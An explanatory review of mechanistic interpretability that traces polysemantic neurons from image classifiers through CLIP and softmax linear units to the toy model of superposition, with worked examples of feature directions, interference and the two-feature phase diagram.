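# Polysemantic neurons, toy models of superposition, and the return to large models

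## What features, neurons and directions are

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining its internal parts. The obvious part to examine is the neuron. Some neurons respond only to one kind of thing in an image, such as a curve or a dog's snout, but many respond to several things with no apparent connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this in a very small network. Much later work on large language models builds on that paper, including work on sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks meant to separate the mixed properties.

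### Activations, axes and directions

A network processes an input layer by layer, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of m numbers is a vector in a space of m dimensions, with one axis per number. In the layers that have neurons, each neuron is one of these axes, and its activity is the vector's value on that axis.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Researchers have not settled on a more precise definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that a human could understand, and any property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

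The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all the features present. The features can be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from feature strengths to activations has to be linear.

Take a layer with two axes. Let "French" have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "dogs" the direction (0.8, −0.6). A text that is French with strength 2 and about dogs with strength 1 then produces

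2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1).

We can recover a feature's strength by multiplying the activations by its direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results (the dot product). For French this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and for dogs 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Both values are exact because the two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), which means their dot product is zero. Neither axis alone represents either feature.

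One reason to expect networks to represent features linearly is that a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. A weighted sum is a dot product, so a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. The early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) are cautious about how widely this pattern holds. One well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

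Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version looks false because language models represent some features, such as the days of the week, around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute, and whether a feature counts as linear can depend on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, for example, linear classifiers did poorly at telling black pieces from white ones (62–75% accuracy) but reached 99% at telling "my" pieces from "yours". Linear representation is built into the toy network, but in a large model it is an assumption, probably one to check feature by feature.

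### Which axes are special

Whether an axis means anything depends on what the network does with it. Layers with neurons apply an activation function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, a common one, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes on which ReLU acts can't be swapped for others.

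Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and mostly reserve the word "neuron" for them. Training somewhat favors aligning features with these axes, because features that share a neuron pass through the same activation function, where they can interfere with each other. Even so, features often don't align with the axes.

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, also contain a vector with no activation function of its own, called the residual stream. It passes from layer to layer, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this reading and writing is linear. One could therefore rotate the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave identically with entirely different coordinates. In principle, then, an axis of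 the residual stream is no more meaningful than any other direction. This argument does not apply to the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that do have neurons.

In trained models, the axes of the residual stream are not entirely arbitrary, since a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a 200-million-parameter model and found that its performance barely changed, so the model did not depend on its particular axes. They suspected that the large values came from Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. In a LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent showed no special axes, which supports this explanation.

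*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It matched each unit of one language model to the unit of another that correlated with it most across 627 sentences, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. So the axes of the residual stream carry slightly more meaning than random directions, and for most purposes one can still treat the stream as having directions and no neurons.

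### Room for more directions than dimensions

A space of m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all at right angles (orthogonal) to one another, such as two on a sheet of paper or three in a room. If features had to be orthogonal, a layer could hold no more features than it has dimensions. It can hold far more if they only have to be nearly orthogonal, and in high dimensions, directions chosen at random usually are.

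The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are orthogonal and −1 if they are opposite. If one direction is fixed and the other is drawn at random, we can rotate the space so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/m, so the typical overlap is about 1/√m. For m = 100 that is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. For m = 10,000 it is 0.01, or about 89.4 degrees.

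An appendix to *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) gives the full distribution of the overlaps, which in high dimensions is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√m. At m = 10,000, an overlap above 0.05 or below −0.05 is more than five standard deviations from zero and occurs in fewer than one pair in a million.

Because large overlaps are so rare, one can add very many random directions before any two come close. *Approximation with Random Bases* (Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues, 2015) showed that, with probability close to one, exponentially many random vectors are all nearly orthogonal to each other. Some overlap is still unavoidable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a classical bound: among n directions in m dimensions, at least one pair overlaps by √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))) or more. For 10,000 directions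 in 100 dimensions, this is 0.0995, almost exactly the typical overlap of a random pair.

### Why sparsity makes overlap tolerable

Overlap causes errors when the network reads a feature back. Suppose the layer with two axes also has a third feature, "mentions a number", in the direction (1, 0). A text that mentions a number and has neither of the other features produces the activations (1, 0). The readout for French is then 0.6 and the readout for dogs is 0.8, although the text is not French and contains no dogs. This false signal is called interference. In general, the readout of a feature is its true strength plus, for every other active feature, that feature's strength times its overlap with the feature being read.

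The false signal from overlapping features grows with the number active at once. Suppose a layer of 10,000 dimensions holds 50,000 features in random directions, each with strength 1 when active. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the false signal from k active features is typically about √k × 0.01. With 20 active features it is about 0.045, which is easy to tell from a true signal of 1, but with 25,000 it is about 1.6, which is too large to pick out the true signal.

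A feature's sparsity, S, is the probability that it is zero on a given input, and its density is 1 − S. Nobody has a list of a language model's features from which to measure sparsity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) states the usual intuition that any one piece of text expresses only a small fraction of the possible concepts.

Sparsity helps most when the readout is nonlinear, as the smallest possible case shows. Shi and colleagues store two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single dimension by pointing them in opposite directions. The layer then holds the first minus the second. A ReLU readout recovers whichever feature is active and fails only when both are active, because they cancel to zero. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, this happens on 0.25% of them, and the expected squared error over the two features is 0.005.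 A layer that stores one feature perfectly and ignores the other has an error of 0.05. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever each feature is active on less than half of inputs. A purely linear readout does far worse, accounting for only half the variance of each feature however sparse they are.

The general theory is compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies when a long vector can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. If at most k of the n entries are nonzero, a number of measurements proportional to k log(n/k) is enough for exact recovery, as long as the recovery procedure can be nonlinear. Garg and colleagues proved that a single fixed linear readout needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k². Exponentially many features can still fit, but far fewer can be active at once than with nonlinear recovery.

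### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is called polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated features. A person judges whether the features are related by looking at examples.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all orthogonal. Anyone can assign ten directions in a plane to ten properties, so assigning directions is not enough to represent features. Shi and colleagues therefore use a definition that requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to be able to recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

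A layer can represent more objects than it has features. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses networks that represent coloured shapes. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects, and a layer can represent them all with eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. This is not superposition, because the layer has only eight features, which combine freely. Olah calls it composition. The two strategies compete, because composition relies on features occurring together and superposition relies on this being rare.

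Neither polysemanticity nor superposition implies the other. In the example of French and dogs, both axes respond to both features, so if the axes were neurons, they would look polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because there are only two features in two dimensions and their directions are orthogonal. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and co-authors in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there, although the layer had enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

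Superposition can occur without neurons, as in a word embedding or the residual stream, so it does not require polysemanticity in the strict sense. The two are more closely connected in a layer that has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the pigeonhole argument that when features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues call polysemanticity "inevitable" in that case, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) takes the same view. The argument establishes only that some neurons respond to more than one feature, not how many do or whether the features on a shared neuron are unrelated.

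A polysemantic neuron alone is therefore fairly weak evidence of superposition. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the overall evidence for superposition as ample, but by late 2026 researchers were disputing whether the first polysemantic neurons had ever been part of that evidence.

### Three kinds of prediction

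The toy network allows a more precise test than looking at neurons, because researchers chose its features and could inspect the direction it learned for each one. The results give three kinds of prediction about larger models.

In the toy network, features settle into regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, and each feature takes up a specific fraction of a dimension. Interference, or overlap between features, increases as features become sparser. The overlaps tend to be negative, and ReLU removes these without causing error when only one feature is active. As a feature's sparsity or importance (the weight that training gives to errors on it) varies smoothly, the best arrangement goes through phase changes, switching abruptly between leaving the feature out, letting it share a dimension and giving it its own. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was at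 least partly peculiar to their model, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

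## Neurons that respond to unrelated things, 2016 to mid-2022

The first polysemantic neurons that researchers studied closely were in image classifiers, networks that name the main object in a photograph. Most early interpretations of these neurons came from two methods. The simpler one is to run a large set of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most, known as dataset examples. They show which images the neuron responds to, but not which part of each image matters. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the neuron could be responding to the dogs or the grass.

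Feature visualization builds an image from scratch instead. It starts from random noise, calculates how to change each pixel to increase the neuron's activity, changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats this many times. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the neuron's activity. The result is mostly meaningless high-frequency patterns unless researchers constrain the process, for example by shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps so that only patterns that activate the neuron despite these changes remain.

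Optimizing an image to activate a neuron usually gives one kind of image, even if the neuron responds to several. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) produced the different kinds separately for neurons in a version of AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier. They sorted the images that most activated a neuron into clusters, averaged 15 images from the middle of each cluster, and started the optimization from each average. For the "grocery store" output neuron, one starting point led to rows of produce and another to a storefront. They called such neurons multifaceted. Produce and storefronts are both signs of a grocery store, so this is not yet polysemanticity.

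Some neurons in the sixth and seventh layers were harder to explain. The visualization of one seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues thought it might be a neuron for "something underwater". It might also be a true mixture of concepts, or the clustering might have failed to separate distinct kinds of image. Two more visualization methods did not settle the question.

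### A neuron for cats and cars

Many of the best-known examples come from InceptionV1, a classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) optimized several images at once for each neuron and penalized similarity between them. For one neuron, optimizing a single image produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. The varied images included fur without eyes, and the dataset examples included a spoon similar in color and texture to dog fur. The neuron mostly responds to a texture, though someone who saw only the dogs and the spoon might have called it polysemantic.

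Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e was harder to explain, because its varied images showed cats, foxes and cars. The penalty used to make the images differ can introduce irrelevant objects, so the images need checking against dataset examples. Still, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took this neuron and others like it as a sign that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. They also found that random directions in a layer often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons did.

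Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used the same neuron, labeled 4e:55, as their main example of polysemanticity. They described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and argued that it was not detecting something these have in common. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, later explained the argument more fully. Feature visualization produced a coherent cat's head with whiskers and, separately, the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron computes "cat or car" rather than responding to a shape that cat eyes and headlights might share.

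This is good evidence against a shared visual detail, but it falls short of the seven lines of evidence that Olah and colleagues had for neurons that detect curves. Besides using feature visualization and dataset examples, they tested those neurons on artificial curves, rotated the images, traced the connections into and out of the neurons, and rebuilt the detectors by setting the weights by hand. Their published case for 4e:55 rests mainly on the first two methods.

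"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) described polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to tracing a network's computations. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that researchers can't examine separately.

### The car circuit

Olah and colleagues also proposed an explanation for such neurons, based on the weights between layers. A positive weight means activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one. In InceptionV1, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. One neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top of its grid with wheels at the bottom.

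The mixed4c car neuron passes its signal to a number of neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than to another car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. The network already had a neuron for cars alone, so it could clearly separate cars from dogs, and they described the later mixing as "in some sense, deliberate". They thought it saved neurons, because if cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them without the car feature having its own neuron.

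The circuit supports only part of this account. The weights show one feature spreading over several neurons, but they don't show that a later layer recovers it, or that the layer it spreads across has more features than neurons, which the current definition of superposition requires. A layer with enough neurons for all its features could also spread one over several neurons. Olah and colleagues wrote that the network does this "presumably" to fit in more features. The circuit became part of the dispute of late 2026.

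### Word senses as sums of directions

Earlier work on language had found something closer to superposition in the current sense. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word even if the word has several meanings. Suppose someone replaced every "tie" in the training text with "tie1" when it meant clothing and "tie2" when it meant a drawn match, and then trained a vector for each. Arora and colleagues proved that, under a simple statistical model of text, the vector for the ordinary word is approximately the average of the two, weighted by how often each sense occurs:

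v(tie) ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) × v(tie1) + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) × v(tie2),

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of occurrences.

To test this, they merged pairs of random words into artificial words with two known meanings and trained vectors for them. They compared each trained vector with the predicted one by cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1. With 10 merged pairs, the similarity was about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still at least 0.75. Two random vectors in the same 300 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.06.

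Real words don't come with labeled senses, so Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to find them. This method searches for a set of directions such that every word's vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. They settled on about 2,000 directions, which they called discourse atoms, with at most five per word. There were almost seven times as many atoms as dimensions in the word vectors.

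For "spring", one atom was close to words such as "brakes" and "suspension", another to "flower" and "lilies", and another to "creek" and "brook". For "tie", the atoms covered clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, cables and, less plausibly, opera singers. Arora and colleagues noted that the last atom or two for a word were often mistakes. They also had the method pick a word's true senses from a list of 20 candidates. It found 75% of them, and 65% of its choices were correct. Non-native English speakers did similarly well.

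This result anticipated both the idea of superposition and the sparse autoencoders later used to look for it. But the researchers chose the number of atoms and the limit of five. Runs from different starting points found largely the same atoms, which supports their choice, although about 100 of these atoms appeared meaningless. A word's vector also always contains all the word's senses, whereas the features in a network's activations change with the input. And because word embeddings have no activation function, the result is not direct evidence about why neurons are polysemantic.

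### Multimodal neurons

Goh and colleagues studied neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. Many neurons near the end of its vision half responded to the same idea in different forms. One was active for photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". The team judged 76% of a random sample of 50 neurons from one layer to be interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable, so most neurons in that layer seemed to have a single, if broad, meaning.

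In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognize photographs of San Francisco, but that nobody had found a neuron for the city or a neat combination of concepts such as "California" and "city". The researchers believed that the information was encoded in the model's activations as a direction or some more complicated shape. This suggests that features need not align with neurons, but it does not show that there are more features than neurons.

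Unusually, the polysemantic neurons in CLIP often responded to things with a superficial link. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called these neurons conjoined. They could not rule out coincidence, but if the pattern is real, it may have causes other than a shortage of space. For example, the model might be unable to distinguish two similar-looking words early in training, and a neuron might keep responding to both after the model has learned the difference.

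They also found that a neuron's meaning can depend on how active it is. They labeled more than 400 images by hand for a neuron associated with East Africa, without knowing how strongly each image activated it. The strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols, but medium responses, which are much more common, were mostly to people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top dataset examples would have missed the responses to ethnicity.

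### Softmax linear units

In language models, polysemantic neurons seemed to be even more common. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, published by Anthropic in June 2022, tried to reduce their number by changing the network. They replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Each activation is then multiplied by its fraction. The effect depends on how many neurons share the activity:

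- (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes approximately (4, 0, 0, 0).
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should make features more likely to get their own neurons during training.

On its own, the new function made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With both changes, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

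Three of the researchers measured interpretability by judging 60 random neurons from each model, without knowing which type of model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages of text that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses.

| Model size | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model |
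|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models is probably real, since it appeared at every size from 1 to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model the gain is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the two types of model, so the new function was not responsible for the whole improvement.

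The improved neurons included one for numbers that count people and separate ones for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. But other features seemed to have become harder to see. LayerNorm enlarges an activation vector that is small overall, so it can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has just shrunk. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This is consistent with the model still using spread-out features at low activation levels, but the check was informal, covered one neuron and was not blinded.

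Elhage and colleagues called the recovery in performance "the first real (albeit circumstantial) evidence" for superposition over other explanations. Performance fell when the activation function suppressed spread-out features and returned when LayerNorm let them through, so performance seemed to depend on them. A more mundane possibility is that LayerNorm helped by making training work better, which was why the team had originally added it.

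They later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability too. It used only the strongest activations, and further experiments made them doubt that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active has only one meaning in general. That inference is especially likely to fail in a network designed to make strong activations easy to interpret. So the figures of 35% and 60% are best read as the shares of neurons that look interpretable when strongly active.

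### Polysemanticity without superposition

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that many researchers favored superposition mainly because it seemed more intuitive than the alternatives. A neuron might appear polysemantic for at least three reasons besides superposition and the accidents of random starting weights.

**Orthogonal features that don't align with neurons.** A layer can spread orthogonal features over several neurons even when it has enough neurons to give each feature its own, as in the example of French and dogs. Training only weakly favors aligning sparse features with neurons, because sparse features rarely interfere with each other, and other pressures in training can outweigh this preference.

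Some calculations also require mixing. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4,

with groups of neurons that approximate the two squares. A neuron that takes x + y as its input is active when either number is large. It looks polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. One could reply that x + y is the real feature and that the observer was wrong to look for x and y.

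The SoLU experiment is some evidence against accidental misalignment, since giving each feature its own neuron should hurt performance only slightly if there are enough neurons. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the calculation needs mixed features, because suppressing necessary mixing would also hurt performance. It is hard to think of a calculation that would need 4e:55 to add "cat" and "car", but nobody had ruled one out.

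**Nonlinear codes.** A neuron might represent one thing at moderate activity and another at high activity, and later layers could separate the two using thresholds. Such a code does not fit the linear representation hypothesis. The East Africa neuron looks a little like this, though its meanings are related and the pattern may only reflect that a flag is stronger evidence of a country than a face is. Theorists have also constructed networks that store information in the binary digits of a single number, with no meaningful directions. These usually need more numerical precision than real networks have, so training probably doesn't produce them. Neither the visualizations nor the SoLU results could rule out milder nonlinear codes.

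A neuron may seem polysemantic because the researcher lacks the concept it represents. For example, a neuron that tracks the entropy of a physical system becomes more active when the system warms up and when two separate gases mix, since entropy rises in both cases. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics might call that neuron polysemantic. Similar mistakes are easy to make in practice. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, until they realized that this pattern helps to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. The turtle and scuba diver neuron may be another case. The visualizations of 4e:55 make this explanation unlikely for that neuron, but Elhage and colleagues conceded that they could not completely rule out some deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car.

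By mid-2022, there was good evidence that some neurons respond to several things and some evidence that networks benefit from spreading features out. Neither shows that a layer has more features than dimensions. Rotating a layer's axes can give each feature its own axis if the features are all orthogonal, but not if they are in superposition. However, failing to find such a rotation doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers also couldn't count the features, because they had no list of them for InceptionV1 or any language model, so they needed a network whose features they had chosen themselves.

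## A toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions, September 2022

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues made up a set of features and trained a very small network to pass them through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct them. They knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network.

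### The data, the network and the loss

Each input x is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The calculations below use the density p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active. Elhage and colleagues think of x as the activations of an imagined, much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

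The toy network has two steps:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The first step compresses the n features into a vector h with only m dimensions. Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i, so h is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, as in the linear representation hypothesis. The second step takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies ReLU. For feature i this gives

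x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ),

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of Wᵢ and the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the feature's own signal and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

These choices are all simplifications. The features are active independently of one another, whereas in real text "is in French" and "mentions Paris" often go together. Most of the experiments give every feature the same sparsity, although some real features are presumably common and others extremely rare. The even spread of values between 0 and 1 was arbitrary, and Elhage and colleagues thought an exponential or power-law distribution would be just as natural. The importance weights stand in for how much each feature helps a real network with its task. For example, a floppy-ear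 detector is very useful for classifying dog breeds. The paper lists estimating the importance and sparsity of features in a real model as an open problem.

The biggest simplification is probably that the toy network only has to reproduce its input, while a layer in a real network uses features to compute new ones. Like the residual stream, the vector h has no activation function of its own, so it has no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues studied neurons in separate versions of the network.

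### Why a linear network keeps only the top m features

Without the ReLU, the network is linear apart from the bias, so its output can vary in only m of n directions. Because the features are independent and equally variable, the network minimizes its loss by giving each of the m most important features its own dimension and using the bias to replace every other feature with its average value.

To show why sharing dimensions doesn't help, Elhage and colleagues adapted a result on linear networks by Saxe and co-authors. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

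Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. They call the first part feature benefit, since it falls to zero as the network represents every feature at full length. The second part is interference. It squares the overlaps, so a negative overlap costs as much as a positive one.

With two features of importance 1 and a single dimension, dropping the second feature (W = [1, 0]) gives a total loss of 1, all from the first part of the loss. Storing the features in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]) removes that loss but adds 2 in interference. Shortening both directions to a squared length of ½ brings the total down to 1, the same as dropping a feature. If the features differ in importance, dropping the less important one is strictly better. A linear network therefore never gains from superposition, however sparse the features are.

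### What the ReLU changes

The ReLU breaks the symmetry between positive and negative overlaps. To see how, Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active. When none are, the only possible error comes from positive biases. When exactly one feature is active, with strength 1, the loss summed over the choice of that feature is

Σ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

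This has the same two parts as before, but the interference now passes through a ReLU, so negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is active.

A negative bias can also make positive interference harmless, but it distorts the signal. Suppose two directions of length 1 overlap by 0.3. If the network lengthens both until their squared length is 1.43 and sets both biases to −0.43, a feature of strength 1 reads back as 1.43 − 0.43 = 1, and the other feature reads back as 0.3 × 1.43 − 0.43 ≈ 0. But a feature of strength 0.5 reads back as only 0.29, and anything weaker than 0.3 disappears.

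Other nonlinear functions can also reduce interference. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyzes a version of the network with no bias and an odd power, such as the cube, in place of the ReLU. Cubing reduces an interference of 0.3 to 0.027, and one of -0.3 to -0.027, but leaves a signal of 1 unchanged.

The one-feature formula works well only when features are very sparse. With 20 features at a density of 0.01, about 91% of inputs with any active feature have exactly one. At a density of 0.1 this falls to 31%, and errors from several features being active at once matter much more.

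### Twenty features in five dimensions

The main demonstration used 20 features and 5 dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last had about a thousandth of the importance of the first. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network and several ReLU networks on data of different sparsity. For each feature, they measured the length of its direction, which is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. They also summed the squared projections of all the other features onto that direction. This sum is zero if the feature has a dimension to itself. If it is 1 or more, some combination of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself.

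The linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the other 15. The ReLU network did the same when features were always active (S = 0). As the features became sparser, it began to represent more than five, first by adding less important features in opposite pairs, with each pair sharing a dimension. The most important features kept their own dimensions at first. At the highest sparsity, every feature was in superposition, some of the interference was positive, and the biases had become negative.

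A larger network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in essentially the same way. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results with their own code, so a programming error is very unlikely to explain them.

The toy network is much stronger evidence of superposition than a polysemantic neuron, because the researchers knew how many features there were, could see the directions overlap, and could check how well the network rebuilt each feature. It shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, at least when the features are sparse and the task rewards keeping as many as possible.

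### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features, each of importance 1, and one dimension, and is simple enough to work out by hand. The network can either keep one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions.

**Dropping one.** With W = [1, 0], the network rebuilds the first feature exactly. The best constant guess for the second is its average, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected squared error is then the variance of the feature. An active feature has an average square of 1/3, so the loss is

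p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

**Sharing.** With W = [1, −1] and zero bias, h = x₁ − x₂, and the network's outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exact. Suppose both are active, with x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2. The outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², and each contributes this error, so the loss is

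p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Dropping a feature adds a loss roughly proportional to p when p is small, because the error occurs whenever that feature is active. Sharing adds a loss proportional to p², because an error occurs only when both features are active. The two losses are equal when p/3 − p²/4 = p²/3, which gives p = 4/7.

| Density p | Loss from dropping one feature | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
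| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |

At a density of 0.1, sharing reduces the loss about ninefold. At 0.8, it doubles the loss.

The figure of 4/7 depends on the distribution of the features. For the on/off features in the example from Shi and colleagues, the crossing was at p = 1/2. It falls to 1/3 if the network guesses the average of the dropped feature, as it does in the 4/7 calculation. That calculation also fixes the weights at 1 and the bias of the shared features at zero. A small positive bias slightly reduces the loss from sharing, so a trained network can still do better by sharing at densities a little above 4/7.

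### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues then varied the importance of the second feature, I, while keeping the first at 1. There are now three candidates, because it may be worth dropping the first feature to make room for the second. In the simple calculation their losses are:

- drop the second feature: I × (p/3 − p²/4)
- drop the first feature: p/3 − p²/4
- share: (1 + I) × p²/6

Sharing is best when I lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and its reciprocal. This range widens as p falls, from 0.67 to 1.5 at p = 0.5 to between 0.057 and 17.5 at p = 0.1. Above p = 4/7, sharing is never the best of the three options, and the network should keep only the more important feature.

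Plotting the best candidate for each density and importance gives a phase diagram, named after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The network ignores the second feature in one region, stores both features in the same dimension in another, and stores only the second feature in the third. All three regions meet at p = 4/7 and I = 1. Crossing a boundary changes the best weights abruptly, for example from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. The loss changes continuously, but its rate of change jumps. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" for any discontinuous change, without the usual requirement that the system be infinitely large.

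"Toy Models of Superposition" compared this with trained networks, varying I from 0.1 to 10 and the density from 1 to 0.01. At each point, it averaged the results of ten networks, excluding the one with the highest loss. The trained networks showed the same three regions, but the boundaries were blurred near the point where they met.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind explained the blurring in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. He solved the two-feature network exactly, leaving out the bias, and found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly from one arrangement to another, so not every boundary in the diagram is sharp. He also found a fourth arrangement at low sparsity, with both weights close to 1/√2. The network then stores only the sum of the two features and outputs half of that sum as its estimate of each.

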